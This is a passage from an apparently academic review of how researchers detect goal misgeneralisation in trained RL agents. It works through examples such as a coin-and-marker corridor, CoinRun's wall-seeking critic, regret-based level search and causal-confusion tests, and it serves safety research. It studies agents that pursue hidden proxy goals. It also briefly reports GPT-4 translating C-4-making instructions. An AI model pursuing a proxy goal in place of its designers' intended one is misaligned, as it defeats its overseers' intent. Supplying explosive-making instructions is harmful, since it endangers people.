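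Rachum and colleagues also propose replacing J in COUNTERPOL with m, to find the smallest change to a policy that would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. This would be simpler than the original, since calculating m requires no new episodes. They have not yet implemented a method that explains such measures, but they provide a driving simulation in which researchers can define them. They also note that choosing the observations is difficult, because a policy's action probabilities may be arbitrary on observations it never encounters. The same problem arises when a picture is edited to show a coin where the agent has never seen one.

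## When does a changed action reveal the goal behind it?

Suppose we move the coin to the left in a picture and the agent runs left instead of right. We have learned that its action in that picture depended on where the coin was. Claiming that the agent is trying to get the coin goes much further. Whether the changed action is good evidence of that goal depends on what agents with other goals would have done in the same picture.

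### A corridor with a coin and a marker

An agent stands in the middle of a corridor. A coin lies at one end, and a marker flag stands at the same end or the other. The designers want the agent to fetch the coin. In training, the coin and the marker are always on the right, and the agent has learned to run right. In the table below, the first letter of each situation gives the coin's side and the second gives the marker's, so LR means that the coin is on the left and the marker is on the right.

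| Policy | RR | LR | RL | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | R | L | R | L |
| Marker-seeker | R | R | L | L |
| Right-mover | R | R | R | R |
| Two-cue agent | R | R | R | L |

All four policies run right in RR, the only situation in training. Moving only the coin gives LR, where only the coin-seeker runs left. Moving only the marker gives RL, where only the marker-seeker runs left. An agent that runs right in both is neither of these, so if the first three policies were the only candidates, it would have to be the right-mover.

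The two-cue agent undermines this argument. It runs left only when the coin and the marker are both on the left. Such a policy is plausible, because a network might have a strong bias towards running right that neither cue can overcome alone. From RR, single edits lead only to LR and RL, where the two-cue agent behaves exactly like the right-mover. An investigator who stopped there would conclude that neither object mattered. Elashkin and Grumberg's exact search would avoid this mistake because it continues past single edits. It would put RR, LR and RL in the robustness region and find LL two edits away, whereas for the right-mover it would find no counterfactual state.

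Every policy has a double of this sort. There are 16 ways to assign a direction to the four situations, and eight of them have the agent run right in RR. The agent's responses to the two single edits divide those eight into four pairs, whose members differ only in LL. The coin-seeker's double runs left for the coin unless the marker is there too. No single edit from RR rules out that policy, although we would probably dismiss it as odd. The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 situations, but a single edit to any one of them can reach only ten others.

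### Adding noise

Trained agents rarely act with perfect consistency. Suppose each agent takes the action its goal calls for 90% of the time and the opposite action otherwise, and that we start by thinking the coin-seeker, the marker-seeker and the right-mover equally likely. We then see the agent run right in LR and right again in RL. The probability of seeing both is

- 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the coin-seeker;
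- 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the marker-seeker;
- 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the right-mover.

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.99, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82.

If the two-cue agent is added to the list and all four policies have equal priors, the posteriors become 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45, because the two-cue agent also gives the observations a probability of 0.81. More single edits will never separate the last two policies, but one trial in LL can. If the agent runs left there, the posterior for the two-cue agent rises to 0.75 and the posteriors for the other three policies fall to about 0.08 each.

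If we had omitted the two-cue agent from the list, the same three observations would have returned each of the three goals to its starting probability of one third. Under each goal, one of the three actions would have to be a slip. This would be unsurprising in three trials, since an agent that slips 10% of the time will slip exactly once in three trials about a quarter of the time. But if the pattern persisted over thirty trials, about ten actions would have to be slips under each goal, when we would expect only three. We couldn't detect this problem from the posteriors alone, because they always add up to 1, however badly every candidate fits.

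These calculations also assume the trials are independent. A deterministic policy shown the same picture ten times will take the same action each time, so we have made only one observation. To get new evidence, we have to vary details that should not matter, such as the background.

### What else a changed action can mean

The evidence in each trial comes down to a ratio. If the agent takes action a′ in the changed state s′, the observation favours goal G₁ over goal G₂ by a factor of

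P(a′ | s′, G₁) / P(a′ | s′, G₂).

A genuine change of action can still leave this ratio at 1. If we move both the coin and the marker to the left, the coin-seeker and the marker-seeker both turn round. This is evidence against the right-mover but does not distinguish between the other two. The nearest counterfactual state can have the same problem. If the smallest change puts a barrier in the agent's way, the agent jumps, whatever it is trying to reach on the other side.

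An object can also affect the action because the agent uses it to locate something else. Suppose there is a closed box at each end of the corridor, and one of them contains the coin. In training, the marker always stood beside the box with the coin, so an agent that pursues the coin will follow the marker. Moving the marker will turn this agent round every time, just as it would turn round an agent that pursues the marker itself. To tell the two apart, we could open the boxes and put the coin in plain view at the end without the marker. If the agent goes to the coin, it was using the marker only as a landmark. If it still goes to the marker, it may be pursuing the marker, or it may never have learned to recognise a coin outside a box.

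The list of goals may also omit the agent's true proxy, as it did for the two-cue agent above. In the corridor, an agent that appears to seek the marker might be heading for anything red, or avoiding the end without a flag. The table can't distinguish these policies from marker-seeking, because all three produce the same actions in all four situations. We could tell them apart only by adding something else to the corridor, such as a red ball or a second flag.

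### A wrong goal or a lost capability

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues something. But an agent may also change its action because the altered picture has confused it. To separate goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, Langosco and colleagues use a statistical test that one of them, Laurent Orseau, had developed with others in 2018. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. On one explanation the system is an *agent* that pursues some reward R. On the other it is a *device*, d, which follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything. Since we know neither the reward nor the rule, each explanation averages over many candidates:

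p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over rewards R;

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over devices d.

The weights η are prior probabilities. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). We can then ask which goal it pursues by calculating the posterior

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R),

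which is the same calculation as in the corridor with a longer list of goals.

Langosco and colleagues tried the test in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals were to reach a particular accessible square or to reach the target wherever it was, all with equal prior probability. An agent moves towards its goal but makes a random move some fraction of the time, and the calculation averages over all such fractions from 0 to 1. A device sees only what kind of square is in front of it (empty, wall, start or target) and has a fixed response to each. The experimenters compared four sorts of trajectory:

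| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in its usual place, agent goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Target moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Target moved, agent finds it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower values in the first two columns indicate better explanations. The agent that goes to the old location gets the same probability, 0.9999, as the one that finds the target, because both head straight for a destination. They differ only in the reward they earn. The wandering agent, which was supposed to have memorised one route and to be lost anywhere else, is classified as a device.

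This tests the definition more than it tests learning, because no network produced the trajectories. For instance, Langosco and colleagues wrote a script that followed the shortest path to the old place, to imitate their trained maze agents. The cases are also about as clear as they could be, and the true goal was always among the candidates. Langosco and colleagues concede that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

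*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further problems with Orseau's method, on which the test relies. First, the method needs behaviour that is complicated enough for a goal to summarise. In our corridor the agent makes only one choice, between left and right, so "it wants to reach the right-hand end" is no better a summary than "it always runs right". Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake a coincidence for a purpose. For example, a rock might block a pipe because it happens to be the right size, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

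### What behaviour leaves open

Research on *inverse reinforcement learning* has long studied how to infer, from an agent's behaviour, the reward it is maximising. Langosco and colleagues draw on Amin and Singh (2016), who distinguished two reasons why a reward may be *unidentifiable*, meaning that behaviour cannot single it out. Representational unidentifiability occurs because some changes to a reward function don't affect how policies rank against each other. For example, no experiment on the agent's choices could detect a doubling of every reward in CoinRun, but the doubling would make no difference to the agent's goal. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when the observed behaviour is optimal for two rewards that call for different behaviour elsewhere. In RR, running right is optimal whether the reward is for reaching the coin or the marker, but in LR the two rewards call for different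 behaviour. Langosco and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralisation to experimental unidentifiability, which new situations can sometimes remove.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise. Let U be the goal that training rewards, Ũ another goal, and S the set of training conditions. There is *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and Ũ if, in every condition in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. If training contains only RR, it is ambiguous between the coin, the marker and running right. Adding LL rules out running right but leaves the coin and the marker ambiguous. Adding LR or RL separates those as well.

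Friedl and colleagues then prove more generally that training may return an agent that misgeneralises to a goal Ũ. The result assumes that the training method may return any agent that is optimal under all the training conditions, and that training is ambiguous between U and Ũ. It also assumes that the two goals diverge substantially, meaning that in some new condition every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U. In one of their examples, developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The system may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

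Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, this shows what training may return, but not how often. But Friedl and colleagues' definition is useful for planning tests as well as training. If a set of test pictures is ambiguous between two goals, adding more pictures of the same sort will not help us tell the goals apart. If two agents pursued those goals optimally, any difference we observed between them would have to come from something other than the goals.

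We might instead use past behaviour to predict what an agent will do in a new situation, without determining its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot and colleagues, 2025), cited by Friedl and colleagues, derives bounds on such predictions. According to Friedl and colleagues, the bounds cover only proxies that remain statistically correlated with the real goal when conditions change. This would leave out the most worrying cases, in which the correlation disappears.

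The agent's beliefs are a further unknown. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider every way an observer could interpret a system as pursuing a goal. Each interpretation pairs a goal with an environment the system is assumed to believe it is in. An interpretation is permissible if the system's policy gives it the best possible chance of achieving the goal at least once in that environment. They show that for every deterministic policy there is some pair for which that policy is the only optimal one. This is because we can always imagine an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible.

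The corridor has less contrived examples. The marker-seeker behaves exactly like a coin-seeker that believes the coin is always beside the marker, whatever the picture shows. The right-mover behaves like a coin-seeker that believes the coin is always on the right. Even if we knew what the agent would do in all four situations, we could not distinguish the wrong goal from the right goal combined with a fixed false belief. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by treating the environment, and in effect the agent's beliefs about it, as known. The distinction may not matter much to the designers of a coin-fetching agent, since the agent fails to collect the coin in either case. But a claim about the agent's goal still depends on an assumption about what the agent can tell from the picture.

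### Intention as a reason for acting

If moving an object doesn't show why it matters to the agent, we might ask what would make the agent's action pointless. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

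Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The left-hand side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right-hand side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y came about regardless. The full definition also restricts the guarantee to the circumstances in which the agent meant to bring the outcomes about, so the agent gets no credit for things that would have happened anyway.

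The requirement that no smaller set would be enough excludes side effects. Ward and colleagues imagine that Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were guaranteed, he would have no reason to start the fire, but if only the destruction of the car were guaranteed, he would still want to start it. So he intended to get the money and not to destroy the car. The definition refers to sets because an agent can have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, but would keep the money if giving brought only one of those benefits.

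In our closed-box example, this definition distinguishes the agent's goal from a cue it uses, which moving the marker could not do. Suppose the agent runs right because the marker is there and the coin is therefore probably in the right-hand box. Guaranteeing that the agent gets the coin would make running left a better option, but guaranteeing that it touches the marker would not, because it would still miss the coin. The agent therefore intends to get the coin and doesn't intend to touch the marker, even though moving the marker would have changed its action.

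To use the definition this way, we need to know what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we fix that outcome, again using the smallest set of outcomes that has this effect. They prove that the two versions agree if the system acts optimally under every possible intervention and departs from a baseline policy only when it gains by doing so. These conditions are strong, and when they don't hold, almost anything that adapts may count as having intentions under the behavioural version.

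Ward and colleagues apply the definition of intention to the CoinRun agents by considering what happens when the coin is directly in front of the agent. The agent from the original training carries on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in various places changes course, so it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked every smallest set of outcomes, which the definition requires, because doing so is infeasible in practice.

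A case with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, shows how the test can mislead. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Fixing the outcome "the user knows how to make C-4" had changed the behaviour, so a naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Either way, the added sentence did more than fix an outcome. The same can happen with a picture, where an edit meant to guarantee the coin may also change what the agent recognises in the scene.

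### Can a frozen policy have a goal?

Kenton and colleagues address the prior question of what makes something an agent. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends up in the opposite one. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If we changed the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would start choosing left, unlike the rock in the pipe, which would not adapt to any change.

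This approach can also separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values only as a means, which Ward and colleagues' definition of intention doesn't do. On their account, a robot that fetches coffee intends to obtain the beans as well as the coffee. Kenton and colleagues would break the link between the means and its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in how slippery the ice was, which shows that it valued its position only as a means. In the game of keys and chests, the corresponding experiment would be to make keys useless for opening chests, let the agent learn this, and check whether it still adapted its behaviour to get keys.

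The phrase "let the agent learn this" raises a problem because most trained policies are *frozen*, meaning they no longer change after training. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that come before the agent settles on a policy, which it can adapt to, from changes that come afterwards. Their definition of agency needs the first kind, but a counterfactual state is the second kind, because we alter the input and keep the policy as it is. Most reinforcement-learning agents would pursue a different policy only if someone retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the training process counts as an agent but the learned policy generally does not.

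Including the training process in the test would not help us find a proxy goal. If someone retrained the CoinRun agent from scratch with the coin always at the left-hand end, it would presumably learn to run left. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the system as a whole would have adapted to the coin's position, since the coin was the only source of reward. The test would recover the goal that the designers put into training, but the trained policy might still be running to the end of the level without regard to the coin.

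Ward and colleagues, and Friedl and colleagues after them, represent an agent as a *policy oracle*, a rule that gives a policy for every possible change in the environment. A frozen policy can also respond to a change, as long as the change is visible in its input. The CoinRun agents, which had no memory and saw only one frame at a time, could respond if the coin moved. But if the game swapped the left and right controls, the frame would look the same, and a frozen coin-seeker would keep running away from the coin. We would be wrong to conclude from this that the coin was not its goal.

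For the same reason, it is hard to guarantee an outcome to a frozen policy. In the corridor, we could put a coin at each end so that the agent would get one whichever way it ran. A coin-seeker would then have no reason to prefer the right. But a network trained only in RR might keep running right from habit, because that was never a mistake during training, so we would learn very little about its goal from its failure to adapt.

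The causal definitions are still useful for designing tests of a frozen policy. Following them, we separate an outcome from the cues that usually accompany it and make the change visible in the policy's input. But the theorem that links changes in behaviour to the agent's own reasons no longer applies, because a frozen network is not optimal under every intervention. The tests can therefore show only how the policy's behaviour varies with its input.

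### Is there a goal to find?

Some philosophers would say that a goal is only a pattern in behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They mainly criticise a measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues in 2024, which rates a system as more directed towards a goal the better we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the result depends on how the observer models the situation. If a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, every route is equally good, so searching is indistinguishable from wandering. With two mice that react to each other, the calculation soon becomes intractable.

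Their most serious objection concerns how finely we describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not come if it could eat the cheese only later. We can add one more condition to any goal described by a list of conditions and get a slightly different goal that still fits everything we have seen. The experiment with the yellow gem and the red line had this problem, since the agent's choice was a mistake only if the designers had wanted lines.

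Rajcic and Søgaard also do not expect looking inside the system to settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. This is a broad conclusion to draw from two simple tasks. They concede that the choice of classifier may have affected the result, and the experiment did not examine what the networks computed when they received an input.

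McGregor and colleagues' theorem seems to strengthen the objection, since it implies that an observer can find some goal and some set of beliefs to fit any deterministic policy. But it also suggests the best reply, which is that the interpretation that always works predicts nothing. It says that the system believes it must do exactly what it does or fail, so only someone who already knows everything the system will do can write it down. McGregor and colleagues themselves doubt that explaining a real agent this way would ever be fruitful, although their framework cannot rank one interpretation above another. By contrast, someone who has seen an agent run right in RR and left in LR, and supposes that it is after the coin, can predict that it will run right in RL and left in LL. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, as the marker hypothesis already has.

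To detect goal misgeneralisation, we need to know whether an agent's behaviour follows the intended goal or something else in situations where the two differ. We don't need to find the one true description of what the agent wants. An agent that seeks coins and one that seeks small yellow discs may act alike until they meet a yellow disc that isn't a coin, and if that possibility worries us, we can put one in the corridor. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to such practical uses, provided that investigators state their modelling assumptions and keep to settings where those assumptions are appropriate. For the corridor, that means naming the goals we compared, the situations we tried and what we assumed the agent could see. Anyone with a copy of the policy can then check a claim such as "this policy follows the marker when the coin is elsewhere".

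## Have changed environments exposed proxies in trained agents?

Researchers have tested whether trained networks learned proxies by changing the environment and recording what the agent does. The results are clearest when researchers already suspected a particular proxy and could build a situation in which an agent pursuing it would behave differently from one pursuing another candidate goal. Finding a proxy that nobody has suspected is harder, and methods for this have so far worked only in small simulated worlds.

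### One agent, two proxies

When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, it might have been heading for the end wall or just running right. Langosco and colleagues followed up their 2022 experiment by separately testing the critic, which estimates future reward, and the actor, which chooses the moves.

One test compared the critic's average estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the end of the level and not with the coin. In a map of the pixels to which the critic's estimate was most sensitive, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The map is consistent with a critic that responds to the wall, but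 only the image comparison showed that the coin could disappear without affecting the estimate.

In a test of the actor, the agent could run through the end wall. In an ordinary level the agent is always to the left of that wall, so heading for the wall and heading right require the same moves, but beyond the wall they require opposite ones. An agent that seeks the wall should stop there or come back, while one that runs right should keep going. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and kept going every time. If those runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that it would stop or turn back in fewer than 3% of cases.

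In these runs, the critic's estimates peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would usually have been in training, and were lower once the agent had passed through. The critic's proxy was therefore the wall, while the actor's was running right, even though training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two components have different inductive biases. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the critic has to estimate how soon a discounted reward will arrive, so it needs some sign that the end is near. The actor only has to choose a move, and running right was a good choice almost everywhere in training.

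Running right may not have been the actor's whole proxy, however. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end. The coin therefore seems to have influenced the agent's route, though too little to change its general direction.

### Changing the picture or changing the game

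The map of sensitive pixels is a *saliency map*, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used such maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one, the evidence was just more saliency maps from other runs of the game. For the other two, the researchers had changed something in the picture, for example by adding an object, to see how the agent responded.

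Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change that an experimenter might make:

- A *distortion* changes pixels but leaves the state of the game alone. Blurring part of the screen is a distortion, and so is adding adversarial noise.
- A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept that the experimenter wants to test. For example, sliding a row of bricks sideways preserves a gap in the row.
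- A *fat-hand* intervention changes the state but unintentionally alters something else that matters. If we move the CoinRun agent to see whether it still heads for the coin, we also change its distance from every enemy.

Experimenters used semantics-preserving interventions to test a popular explanation of agents that play Breakout well. In the game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and the explanation is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. One trained agent's saliency map did highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved. Instead, it faded when the experimenters slid the bricks left and grew stronger when they slid them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the highlight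 depended on where the tunnel was.

This test keeps the supposed reason for the agent's action and checks whether the response stays the same, whereas a search for a counterfactual state looks for a change that alters the action. The response measured here was the saliency map, not the path of the ball. The result therefore removes a piece of evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it doesn't directly show that the agent would fail to aim at a tunnel in a new place. To find out, we would have to let the game continue from the altered state and record where the ball went.

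Atrey and colleagues measured how well an agent played Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. Because the game is deterministic, an agent can also use the score to track how far it has got along a familiar route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways. They fixed it for the whole game, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, or replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.

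The agent did worse under these changes, to differing degrees, usually because it died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed, and differences in saliency correlated only weakly with differences in reward (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27). The experiment exposed causal confusion, since the displayed score should not affect whether the agent turns left or right. However, by the definitions used here, this looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that dies early is not competently pursuing another goal.

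The other Amidar study shows why an intervention can be more informative than a recording. Enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies became less salient as it got further from the player (r = −0.275). When the experimenters moved that enemy themselves, the correlation almost disappeared (r = −0.028), and they found no significant effect for the other four either. Something else in the recorded game had presumably varied with distance.

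All of these experiments used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. A game like Breakout stores its state and draws each picture from it. Testing the hypothesis that an agent aims at tunnels requires changing the bricks. If we change them in the game's state, the game draws the new picture, and everything that depends on the bricks changes too. If we edit the pixels instead, the bricks stay where they were, so the ball will still bounce off a brick we have painted out. No state of the game corresponds to a blurred picture, so the network's response to it may be arbitrary.

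Atrey and colleagues concede that careful pixel editing could have produced the same Breakout images. For a single decision, the network's output does not depend on how the image was made. But identifying a goal usually requires observing the agent over many steps, and the game has to respond properly at each of them. In CoinRun, repainting the image could not have let the agent run through the wall, and the two proxies implied different moves only beyond the wall. However, changing the state requires a simulator that allows it, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with a memory.

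### Checking every feature in turn

In CoinRun and Breakout, the experimenters knew what they were looking for. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, present a method that checks many features for causal confusion without knowing which of them is misleading. It requires a state that comes as a list of named features, such as a taxi's coordinates or the colour of a traffic light. The method has five steps:

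1. **Choose critical states.** A state s is critical if V(s) > V(s′) for every state s′ that the agent can reach from s with one action, where V is the value function for the agent's policy. These are states in which the agent is about to earn a large reward, such as when a taxi has arrived at its passenger.
2. **Change one feature.** In each critical state, the method sets a feature f to a value v, written do(f = v), and treats the result as a new environment. With N features and M values for each, there are N × M such environments for every critical state.
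3. **Keep the unfamiliar ones.** The novelty of a state is 1/√n if it occurs n times in recorded play, and 1 if it never occurs. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9. Since 1/√2 is only 0.71, this leaves states that occurred at most once.
4. **Train policies on subsets of the features.** A single network learns a separate policy for each subset. In every training episode the method picks a subset at random, hides the other features and updates only the policy for that subset.
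5. **Compare returns.** The original policy and the subset policies each play a few steps in every changed environment. If the original policy does much worse than one of the others, the method reports causal confusion.

The comparison in the last step is necessary because the original policy might perform poorly only because the change made the task impossible, for instance by putting the destination out of reach. In that case, all the subset policies should fail too. If a policy that can't see a certain feature succeeds where the original fails, the task was possible, and the original policy's use of that feature is a likely explanation for its failure.

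Gajcin and Dusparic ran a test in the Taxi grid world, where they added a description of the passenger that correlated strongly with the destination. They trained a policy with the destination scrambled, which forced it to rely on the description. The method identified 16 critical states, examined about nine changed environments for each, and flagged confusion in four states. In all four, the taxi had reached one of the four possible destinations and was about to drop the passenger off. A policy given the destination but not the description did much better when the destination changed. The method flagged no confusion in the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter.

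Gajcin and Dusparic's other test used a car that had to follow another vehicle through a traffic light. The faulty policy ignored the light and copied the vehicle in front, which was safe as long as that vehicle obeyed the rules. The test had two critical states, with an average of 14 changed environments each. The method reported confusion at the traffic light, when the light was red and the vehicle in front drove on. For both tests, they then trained a corrected policy that used the right features in the problematic states, and the method found nothing wrong with it.

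These results show that the method can work, but the experimenters made the problem fairly easy. They had planted the faults, and they chose by hand which subsets of features to try. They used four of the 32 possible subsets in the taxi world, which has five features, and three of the 64 in the traffic world, which has six. Each selection included a subset without the misleading feature. Someone who didn't know what was wrong would have to try many more, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The bike-sharing task that Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic used in 2026 has 38 features, which give about 275 billion subsets. A person also had to examine the reported environments and work out where in the state space the policy needed different features.

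The choice of critical states could also hide a proxy, because it relies on the agent's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. CoinRun's critic gave high values to the end of the level, regardless of the coin. A coin on a ledge halfway through would not make the agent's position there critical, so the method would not test whether the agent ran past it. Because the method changes one feature at a time, it would also miss a policy like the two-cue agent, which turns round only if two objects move together.

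### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

Instead of changing features one by one, we can search for whole levels in which the agent earns much less than it could have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to train agents. They define the *regret* of a policy π in a level θ as

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. An agent that pursues a proxy optimally has no regret in a level where the proxy and the intended goal call for the same behaviour. In a proxy-distinguishing level its regret may be large. A program that looks for high regret will therefore tend to find proxy-distinguishing levels, although nobody has told it what the proxy is.

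In regret-based training, such a program keeps choosing levels in which the current agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent has learned to run to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese, the program will tend to choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent changes its behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee that ordinary training lacks: if training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest possible value, the policy earns within ε of the maximum under any mixture of levels from the game.

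The guarantee assumes an ideal search, so the researchers tested two existing algorithms. *Prioritised level replay* draws levels from the usual training mixture and reuses those with the highest estimated regret. *ACCEL* also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept, so it can explore variations of a useful level. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

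Both algorithms usually found distinguishing levels and used them far more often than their share in the training mixture. In the game with cheese in the corner of a maze, a 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in every version of regret-based training, and some versions needed less. Ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL did best when it could calculate the regret exactly, preventing misgeneralisation in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

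The maximum reward for a level is usually unknown in practice, so the more realistic versions estimated regret as the highest total reward the agent had ever achieved in the level minus its current average. This estimate fails if the agent has never done well there. For example, if the best possible total is 0.9 and an agent that always runs to the corner earns 0, its true regret is 0.9. But if the agent has never reached the cheese, its best total so far is also 0, so the estimated regret is 0 and the program discards the level that would have exposed the proxy. Something similar seems to have happened in the game of keys and chests. The distinguishing levels contained few chests, which made high totals hard to achieve by chance, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

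The search also depends on which levels it can reach. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, replaying levels could not prevent misgeneralisation, but ACCEL still could if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. RACCER has the same limitation because it searches only among reachable states.

Although Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed this as a training method, they also tested trained policies on something close to a series of counterfactual states. They kept the maze layout and the mouse's starting position fixed and moved only the cheese, which gave 122 levels. The policies differed by degree in how reliably they sought the cheese rather than the corner. With better training methods or a larger share of distinguishing levels, the mouse reached the cheese in more of the 122 levels. A single edit could therefore have made some of these policies look sound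 or faulty, depending on where it put the cheese.

We could also run a regret search against a frozen policy. It would return levels in which the policy does badly, but a policy can do badly because it can't act competently there. To show that an agent has misgeneralised, we also have to check that it does well by the proxy, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did for the agents from ordinary training. Someone has to name the proxy to make that check, although the levels the search returns should make this easier. The search also requires a reward function that remains correct in unusual levels. Such a function is easy to write for a mouse looking for cheese, but designers often specify rewards with ordinary situations in mind.

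### Putting two objects in front of many agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on a much larger scale. Their agents learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They first trained 12 agents on one goal each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced another 96 agents, for a total of 108.

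The experimenters then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal in training. These form 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each. Many pairs separate features that had always occurred together in training. For instance, an agent that has learned to find a red cross may have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring.

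It was not obvious that the agents would choose consistently, since nothing in their training rewarded a preference between two unfamiliar objects. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess players have ratings. If the objects A and B have scores a and b, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, averaged over a larger set of 298 agents and excluding near-ties. Some of these agents had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The result shows that we can learn a good deal about what an agent will do with some pairs of objects by testing it with others. It doesn't measure how well we can predict an agent's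 choices from its training, because the scores come from other choices by the same agent.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. The agent that had trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The one that had trained on a red diamond did the opposite, and strongly preferred red objects but had only a weak preference for diamonds. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training. It describes each object by a list of features φ, with a 1 for each feature that the object has and a 0 for the others. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a goal φ, the value of another object φ′ as a fraction of the goal's own value is

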